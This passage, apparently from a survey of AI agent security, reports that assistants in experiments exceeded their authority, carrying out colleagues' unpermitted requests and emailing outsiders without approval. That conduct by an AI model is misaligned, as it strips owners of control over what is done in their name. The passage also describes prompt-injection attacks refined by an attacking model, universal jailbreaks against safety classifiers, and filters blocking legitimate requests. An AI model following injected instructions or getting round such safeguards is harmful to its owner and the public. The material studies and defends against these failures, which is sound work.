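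The researchers had designed the pairs to keep vocabulary from giving the attacks away, so the result doesn't show how the detectors perform on cruder attacks. But according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble tactics used to deceive people, and detecting them is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

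Training a model against prompt injection did not solve the problem either. The trained model sent more unauthorised replies, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that current safety training may make agents both less useful and less secure. The experiment doesn't establish the cause, but perhaps training a model to look for commands in an email doesn't help it detect false statements.

In the main attack experiment, the owner's request never authorised the assistant to send anything. An attacking model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote emails to make the assistant reply anyway and revised them after each failure, with up to three series of 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. When the assistant was also Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacks succeeded in 145 scenarios, or 96.7%, compared with 0.67% for emails that nobody had revised. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. The researchers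 then sent the most successful emails, unchanged, to other models:

| Assistant | Success of unrevised emails | Success of emails refined against Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 92.6% |

These figures are strong evidence that a low failure rate on a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to how often an attacker who adapts will succeed. They don't confirm the theorem, though, because the assistant had evidence that it could have used. Its owner had asked only for something like a summary, and the supposed permission came from an outsider's email. A rule that only the owner's own messages can authorise a reply would have stopped every attack, but the assistant would then also ignore genuine permissions that arrive by email. The assistant was also instructed to send appropriate replies directly without asking its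 owner first, which ruled out an obvious precaution.

More recent models have done much better in a different test. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when an automated check reviewed their actions, and an average of 0.09% succeeded without additional safeguards. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own programming tool, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with a similar check and 19.03% with full access. So it seems unlikely that training generally makes models worse at resisting injection. But the attacks had been refined against an older Claude model, not the ones tested, so the near-zero rates may not hold against an attacker who keeps revising the attacks.

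Assistants also exceeded their authority when nobody was attacking them. In 300 scenarios, an owner let the assistant handle one kind of request from a particular colleague, who then asked for something else. With no earlier requests to learn from, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 did what the colleague asked in 30 to 36% of cases. After one to ten permitted requests, the rate fell to 7% for Claude and about 24% for the other two, while all three still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests.

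Some of these violations are debatable. In one published example, the owner tells the assistant to "make or update tasks" when a colleague asks, and the researchers count it as a violation if the assistant then marks a task as high priority. Many human assistants would do the same. In another, the owner has told the assistant to check with him before any approvals, so approving an expense at a colleague's request without checking is a clear violation.

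Another experiment suggests that a simple instruction can reduce unapproved emails to outsiders. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained an internal task that the assistant was free to do and a request to write to an outsider, which the assistant's owner had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the owner added that external communication needed her sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two, and all three models still completed nearly all the internal tasks.

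Zero violations in 100 scenarios still provides only statistical assurance. The boundary was also a sentence in the conversation, like the one that Yue's assistant lost.

### Verified senders and approval by the owner

A cryptographic signature can prove that an email came from a particular account, but not that its contents are true. If the department head signs the approval herself, that is enough, unless somebody has taken over her account. But if a customer signs an email saying "the department head approved this", the signature proves only that the email came from the customer's account, and the assistant still has to check whether the department head approved.

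Asking the owner is another form of verification, but it works only if she pays attention and has information that the assistant lacks. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its programming agent, Claude Code, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that had no effect if approved. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them more careless, and Anthropic used the results to justify making the automated check its default.

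Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether users are better protected when they set standing rules in advance. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who set rules such as "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than those who approved each action separately. The participants with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

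Asking users fewer, better questions may work better than asking more. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that a prompt with no context leaves the user essentially guessing. In the refund case, even a careful owner who sees only the email has the same evidence as her assistant, so the theorem applies to her too, and she has to telephone the department head to check the approval.

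### The comparison with human employees

A human clerk with the same evidence would face the same two error rates, so the theorem does not describe a defect specific to AI. Companies have long accepted that customers will sometimes deceive their staff. OpenAI gives the example of a customer-service worker who can issue refunds, but whose employer's software limits how much each customer can receive. It recommends placing the same controls on an AI agent as on a human in that position.

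The Decoder objected to an earlier version of this comparison in December 2025, arguing that con artists exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw. The objection doesn't affect the theorem, which holds for any decision-maker, but it is a fair criticism of the experiments, where the assistants misread evidence that they had. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Raghavan and Schneier, Schneier on Security, 2026) describes some defences that people have and models lack. A drive-through worker who finds a request odd can stop and ask the boss, whereas a model tends to make the decision itself. Raghavan and Schneier attribute this overconfidence to choices in training, and say that nobody knows how much of the wider problem is inherent in language models. People can be fooled too, as when a man posing as a police officer on the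 telephone persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees.

Attackers can also rehearse in private against a copy of the model behind an AI assistant, as the attacker in the main experiment did for up to 45 attempts, and then send the email that works to everyone whose assistant runs on that model. They couldn't practise on a clerk in the same way, because the clerk would probably notice the repeated attempts.

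A cap on refunds, like the $500 limit on the traveller's purchases, doesn't depend on anyone recognising a lie, although a human will have to approve larger refunds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that filtering text without limiting what the system is authorised to do treats the symptom, and that limiting its authority addresses only part of the cause. Some designs therefore also keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions.

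*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a narrower guarantee, that an injection discloses only what a genuine request would also have disclosed. In its example, Alice authorises her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection makes the agent send the calendar in reply to an email that doesn't ask for one. The agent has disobeyed Alice, but the definition counts this injection as secure because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the agent can also read a private reset code, the guarantee fails, because a different injection can make the agent send the code, which no request for a meeting would have obtained.

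## Layered safeguards: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A refund cap works because the harm it prevents can be defined simply, as an amount of money above a limit. No such simple rule separates a chemistry lesson from instructions for a nerve agent. Developers therefore use several layers of safeguards against dangerous text, each of which sometimes fails. The best argument that these layers can still be enough is that a serious attacker must succeed at many steps, and the layers don't have to stop all of them. The proofs about prompts and filters show that successful attacks exist, but not that anyone has the resources to find them.

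*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) applies this argument to someone without scientific training who wants a model's help to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He can't check the answers, so they must be reliably correct, and he needs detailed answers for nearly every step of a long process. In the researchers' tests, the most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If that means an independent 60% chance at each step, an attacker would get full answers for every step of a ten-step process only 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, of the time.

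The researchers present a similar calculation as an illustration, not an estimate. The calculation's assumptions are easy to challenge. A chemist who lacks a single step needs only one answer, so her chance is 60%. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, which they are not if one trick works on every question.

### Why the target is a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues call such a trick a universal jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and produces detailed harmful information. It effectively removes the model's safeguards and raises the 0.6% to near certainty. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, therefore count their filters as successful if they stop universal jailbreaks, even when some harmful answers get through.

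This goal disappointed Willison, who wrote in February 2025 that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. He is right about the chemist and any harm that a single answer can cause. The narrower goal is easier to defend when the user is a novice attempting a long procedure.

The filters also cover only a few topics. A filter will block some legitimate questions on every topic it covers, and a developer will accept that more readily where a failure could kill thousands of people than where it would produce an insult. The developer also has to write down what is forbidden, which is feasible for making known chemical weapons but not for harm in general. Even a perfect filter of this kind would not prevent most misuse or stop an assistant from deleting its owner's email.

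### From written rules to filters

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, in this case harmful and harmless text. Anthropic's developers begin with a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of the kinds of content they permit and forbid. On chemical weapons, for example, they forbid content about purifying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

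A model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers use software to translate and reword these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks and generate new attacks. They add a pool of harmless requests and train two language models on the whole collection, one to filter input and the other to filter output. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

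The input filter reads the whole prompt. The output filter works while the model is still writing. After each token, it estimates

p(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ),

the probability that the complete answer will be harmful (*y* = 1), given its first *k* tokens. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. A filter that waited for the end would either delay every reply or judge text that the user had already read. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

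The filter also depends on the software around it. During the first tests, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer.

### What the 2025 tests found

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine contained such answers to more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unfit for release.

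The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it with thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks, including kinds left out of the training examples. These succeeded 86% of the time against a model with safety training alone and 4.4% of the time once the filters were added. On 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The filters also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. This version was therefore usable, but its 4.4% jailbreak rate was measured on a fixed set of attacks rather than against people who could revise theirs.

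In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 got past at least one question, and those 339 spent about 3,700 hours trying. None of them got past all eight in the first five days, but four did in the last two. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered a borderline case of one.

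The filters had thus failed at their one task within a week. Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the challenge, although in practice it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weakness. The first point applies mostly to novices, since an expert can often recognise a good answer. How much the second matters depends on how quickly Anthropic would have noticed the attack.

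### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began *Constitutional Classifiers++* by having more people attack a system of the 2025 design. The testers found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of these attacks got answers to all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find.

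Part of the problem was that one filter checked the prompt and the other checked the answer, so neither checked them together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single filter that reads the answer in the context of the prompt. Testers found high-risk vulnerabilities less than half as often, but the new filter used 50% more compute.

The final system gets the cost down by checking most traffic very cheaply. A linear probe takes the numbers that represent the text inside the guarded model, multiplies them by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness. The model has already computed the numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go on to a second filter, a separate language model, and the system then combines the two scores:

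z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(filter).

The probe can afford many false alarms because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

| System | Computing cost of the filters (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter for prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
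| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, and that its refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025. The new rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design, so the saving in compute is the more impressive improvement.

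Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 such vulnerabilities. If discoveries were random and independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%, so luck could explain the difference. A bounty programme can also miss universal jailbreaks. Participants in the programme for the third system in the table found none, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

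### What a second filter adds

If two filters each miss 1% of attacks, and their misses are independent, together they miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01%. More generally, the rate at which both fail is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Suppose half of the attacks that get past filter A also get past filter B. The second factor is then 50% instead of 1%, and the two filters together miss 0.5% of attacks, or about 50 in 10,000 instead of one. Adding filter B only halves the failures, whereas it would cut them a hundredfold if the two filters failed independently. If the shared misses come from a weakness that every available filter has, a third or fourth filter won't bring the rate below 0.5%.

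Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of adding layers to a sample of their testers' prompts. With safety training alone, 14% succeeded. An input filter reduced this to 2%, and an output filter to 0.5%. The output filter therefore missed a quarter of the attacks that had beaten the input filter. This 25% is the figure that matters for the combination, however well the output filter does on attacks in general. (Even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the safeguards.)

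Combining a probe with a separate language model should help, because they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attempted jailbreaks were less closely correlated with the language model's than two separate language models' scores were with each other, and that the combination outperformed either alone. But both learned from examples based on the same written rules. If the rules omit a danger, both may miss it, and aircraft engineers try to rule out this kind of single failure. Attackers also deliberately look for attacks that both layers miss, so the layers may be less independent against new attacks than their correlation on old ones suggests.

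### Wider filters for current models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity as well as biology. Cybersecurity rules are harder to write because a company's engineers and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same program. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the solution a "safety margin": the filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

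The safety margin has a drawback for users because flagged requests usually go to a less capable Claude model. This is milder than a refusal but still a loss to someone who chose the better model. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, gives a fallback rate of under 5% at launch. That isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% in the table, but it suggests how much more disruptive a filter can be when it covers more topics. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions that triggered the switch as "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic later changed the biology filters to reduce false alarms.

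Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes a probe followed by a trained filter, as in the successor system. The filters caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own test of cybersecurity coverage. They raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but more than the filters for Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model. Anthropic calls jailbreaking these safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible" and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

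"Critical" is the highest of five levels on a scale that Anthropic has drafted with other companies. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. A report of no critical jailbreaks therefore does not rule out less severe ones. Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so a jailbreak could now cause real harm.

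Fable 5.2, the current version, keeps the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

### Accounts, monitoring and repair

The company that runs a model also knows something about its users. Anthropic lets security teams and life scientists apply for less restrictive safeguards, so those who prove their identity and their work can regain some of the usefulness that the standard safeguards remove. It also requires most users of Fable models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which gives them less privacy.

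Monitoring can tolerate more false alarms than a filter that blocks requests, because the user doesn't notice them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. On Fable 5, it flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 100 conversations in a million deserved urgent attention, the method would flag 94 of them and about 10,000 others. Reviewers would therefore need a good ranking to find the urgent ones, and each assessment does include a priority score. The 94% also leaves out any misuse that the stronger classifier missed, and a jailbreak that misled Claude during the conversation might mislead its assessment too. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse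 that other methods had missed.

Closing accounts makes repeated attempts expensive. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, roughly the rate at which testers found a high-risk vulnerability in the successor system, and a 1 in 100 chance of getting the account closed. The chance of success before the account closes is then about

(1/200,000) ÷ (1/200,000 + 1/100) ≈ 1/2,000,

so the attacker would need some 2,000 accounts. Without closures, a program could make all 200,000 attempts from one account. The 1 in 100 is invented, and an attacker who learns from each closed account would need fewer, but the example shows how a filter that fails occasionally can contribute to much stronger protection. The blocked attempts tell the company whom to investigate.

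Fixing safeguards after a successful jailbreak limits how long it remains useful. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality. It then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The controls lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

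This shows that a developer can repair a known weakness within weeks under strong pressure, but it may take longer without that pressure. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak he had described in July still worked and that the company did not answer his emails. Layers can also be missing without anyone outside the company knowing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the filters had been off for these chats for 11 months, which Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. Contractors are less likely than strangers to be attackers, but a filter cannot catch harmful content in conversations it does not check, however low its miss rate.

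### Whether attackers' effort counts as assurance

Outside testers have kept finding failures. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could bypass the safeguards on every system it tested. However, the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models.

Developers and their critics can read that result in opposite ways, partly because they count different things as a failure. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that users had within days bypassed the model's restriction on creating cyberattacks. When one researcher claimed a jailbreak that month, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that bypassing the model's own refusals does not disable the separate filters. Breaking one layer is different from breaking them all, but it makes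 protection depend more on the remaining layers.

A safeguard that can eventually be broken is still useful if breaking it takes enough effort. Testing laboratories, for example, rate safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools. Those minutes matter because a burglar who needs 30 may be caught after 20. But a burglar must spend that time on every safe, whereas one person can spend 30 hours finding a jailbreak and then give it to thousands of others. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore protects well only if the company notices a jailbreak and repairs the weakness before the jailbreak spreads.

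Hours of human work are also an unreliable measure of a safeguard's strength, because an attack that once took 30 hours may take one as automated tools improve, even if the safeguards stay the same. The experts who beat the two-filter system used such tools, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes government testers whose software refined a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Any estimate of effort should therefore include its date and describe the attacker, and new models need new tests. The UK institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

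The effort needed to break the safeguards is not a strict guarantee, and it isn't quite the statistical assurance defined at the start either, because calculating a probability of failure also requires estimates of how many attackers there are and how hard they will try. Thirty hours of expert work may be an effective barrier for a novice with a few evenings to spare, but a government's hacking unit could assign a team to the problem for months.

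### Models that anyone can download

The filters, probes, monitoring and account checks all run on the developer's computers. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can run it without them and practise attacks in private indefinitely. The developer can't close that person's account or fix the downloaded copy. Safety training stays in the parameters, but retraining can remove it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training text, as O'Brien and colleagues did, protects such a model better, though not completely.

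Other companies' models also limit how much the filters on a private model can achieve. Anthropic considered Amazon's jailbreak minor because several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from another developer, could find the same flaws. For the same reason, its severity scale gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to the tools attackers already have. A filter therefore loses most of its value against a particular danger once a downloadable model can provide the same help. Until then, the filter delays attackers, which gives software companies time to fix the flaws that a more capable model would find. Delay gives less lasting protection against chemical weapons, because a working recipe for a nerve agent will be as dangerous in five years as it is now.

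## Designs that restrict what the AI can do: CaMeL and its successors

Unlike filters such as Anthropic's, software that enforces a payment limit doesn't have to interpret the meaning of a text. Some researchers therefore accept that people will keep fooling language models, and try to guarantee limits on what the system around the model can do.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle behind this work, which is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that anyone will soon make the models themselves immune. Computer vision researchers have tried for over a decade to stop deliberately altered images from fooling their models, without solving the problem. Defences for language models have fared similarly so far. Kolluri,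 Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite a study in which attackers beat one combination of defences every time and 12 others with similar ease.

The simplest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe is the action selector. For example, a shop's customer types a request, and the model chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to the customer's last order. The model never sees the result of the action, so nothing in the shop's data can influence it. This is close to the mail program with three buttons, except that a language model presses them. CaMeL, the best-known design that restricts what the model can do, is meant to keep much more of the model's usefulness.

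### How CaMeL carries out a request

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL develops Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead.

Suppose Alice tells her assistant: "Send the budget to Bob. His address is in Monday's meeting notes." The privileged model sees this request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a program:

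```
notes   = read_file("Monday meeting notes")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
budget  = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and passes them to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The interpreter doesn't pass that address to the privileged model, whose program refers to it only by the variable name `address`.

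The interpreter also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they differ from Hardy's, which let their holder use a file. The address's label shows that it came from the notes, and the budget's label lists the people who may read it.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed policies. An email policy might allow an attachment to go only to people who already have access to it. The interpreter then sends the email if Bob has access to the budget, and otherwise blocks it or asks Alice.

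Now suppose that an attacker has tampered with the notes, adding an instruction to forward Alice's passwords and replacing Bob's address with the attacker's. The instruction has no effect, because the program contains no line about passwords and the quarantined model can't add one. The false address is more dangerous, because the program takes the address from the notes, and only the policy stops it from sending the budget there.

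Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, name these two protections. Control flow integrity means that untrusted text can't change which tools run, in what order or on what conditions. Data flow security means that it can't corrupt the values passed to those tools. Separating the two models provides only control flow integrity, and data flow security depends on the policies. In a rerun of CaMeL reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model when the policies were switched off. Every attack failed once they were on, but the system also completed far fewer tasks.

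The policy also can't distinguish Bob's real address from the attacker's if Bob is a consultant who has never had access to the budget. Both addresses fail the same check, just as a rule against outsiders' permissions also blocks genuine permissions.

### Completed tasks on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Agents work in simulated versions of an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack, and some of the text they read contains injections. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The owner can therefore delegate about a twelfth fewer tasks to CaMeL.

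That is a modest drawback, but its size depends heavily on the model. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with 15 openly available models, most of them small enough to run on a personal computer. When nobody was attacking, CaMeL completed 24.9% of the tasks, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs. CaMeL also used over three times as many tokens, partly because it repeatedly had the models repair their programs. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes a different failure with the model MiniMax-M2.7. Although the attack failed, the model usually wrote a program that looked up the necessary information and then stopped before finishing the task.

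Better models should reduce this problem. In the Gemma 4 family, the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest. But better programming skill doesn't help when the assistant can't know what to do until it has read the outside text.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control uses labels to restrict where data can go, and computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models in a system called FIDES. Each piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, which is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it.

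When the system combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result takes the stricter label in each respect:

- integrity(*xy*) = trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted;
- readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

A model's output takes the combined label of everything in its context, since nobody can tell which parts of the input affected it. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both. FIDES then enforces two main rules. A consequential action may go ahead only if trusted data alone led to it, and information may go only to people allowed to read it.

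An ordinary agent under these rules would no longer be allowed to act once it had opened an email. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does, but lets the planning model see a little of it. Suppose the owner asks her assistant to read three emails and, if one proposes a meeting, to add it to the calendar. The planner has a quarantined model answer "yes" or "no", sees only that answer, and then either stops or creates the event, using details that it never sees. A stranger can invent a meeting or falsify its time, but can't get the assistant to forward a file. A yes-or-no answer is usually too short to carry an instruction, but it can still be enough to do harm if the question is whether the department head approved a refund.

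With GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent on AgentDojo. None succeeded when the software enforced the policies, not counting cases that Costa and colleagues excluded because the benchmark misjudged them or the policies permitted them. The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Tasks that depend on what the agent reads | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
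|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5% | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 10% | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

The losses are largest in banking and Slack, where the right action often depends on outside text. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies prohibit. The loss in travel occurred because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

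One task was to change the password if a transaction looked suspicious. The decision should have depended on the transaction descriptions, but these were untrusted text that the planner could not see. It could see the amounts, so it treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. No injection could have caused this, so the guarantee held, but the account owner may not have wanted a large payment alone to trigger a password change.

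The guarantee is also formally limited to data that the system sends directly. It doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the order in which the assistant uses its tools. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger property because it would have prohibited nearly all outside communication once the assistant had read anything confidential.

### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, think such comparisons are unfair to restricted designs. An undefended agent completes more tasks only if nobody has to approve its actions, but in practice most agents ask for approval before doing anything consequential. An agent with labels needs to ask only when an action would break a policy.

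They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents could finish without any approval. Using the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Prudentia gives the planner the policies so that it can look for a permitted way to do the task. It can also ask the owner to endorse a piece of text, such as an email listing ten jobs, once instead of approving each job separately. Since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, asking less often may matter more than a few points of task completion.

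But when the owner endorses an email, she vouches for everything in it. If the ninth of the ten jobs came from an attacker and she doesn't notice, the software will treat that job as if she had asked for it. The labels also don't help when the planner misunderstands her request, and Kolluri and colleagues give this as a reason to keep some approvals.

### Planning without seeing the screen

AgentDojo's tools have names like "send email", so a policy can refer to what they do. Many agents instead operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking. A click might open a menu or delete a folder, depending on what is under the pointer, so a policy about clicks would do little to distinguish harmless actions from harmful ones.

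Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this kind of work without policies of that sort. Before anything appears on the screen, the planner writes a program covering every situation it predicts, with instructions such as "if there is a cookie notice, close it". These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo. They report that the system keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. At the first attempt, the restricted system completed 28% of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had managed without the restriction.

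Injected instructions can't add a step to such a program. But false information on the screen can still make it take a branch the attacker prefers, such as one that clicks on an advertisement. The extra checks Foerster and colleagues tried didn't reliably prevent this.

### A proof about withdrawing tools

The simplest restriction is to take risky tools away from the agent as soon as it reads something untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) proves when this is enough for the narrower kind of security in the example of Alice's calendar, where an injection can disclose only what a genuine request could also have disclosed. Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs, checked the whole theory of about 31,600 lines.

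In one example, Alice asks for a summary of an email while her assistant has her account number in memory. If the assistant can also fetch web pages, an injection in the email can make it send the number to an attacker. A "fence" prevents this by having software outside the model withdraw the assistant's web access when it opens the email. The model may still try to follow the injection, but the software blocks the attempt. By the theorem, a fence makes every plan secure in this sense if it withdraws every tool that an injection could call, does so no later than the first read of untrusted data, and never restores them.

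If the assistant reads the email, then the account number, and only then gives up its tools, an injection in the email can act before the tools are gone. Giving up the tools after reading the email but before reading the account number isn't safe either, because the assistant may still hold other secrets from earlier work.

Approval by the owner has a similar weakness. Suppose Alice approves sending one message, but the software doesn't tie her approval to a particular message. An injection can use her approval to send private data, and the software then blocks the reply she wanted to send. An approval therefore has to cover the message's exact contents. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether a secret is identical to the approved reply.

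The theorem applies to every way in which a model might misread a text as an instruction, so it doesn't rely on the model being good at resisting attacks. It has other conditions:

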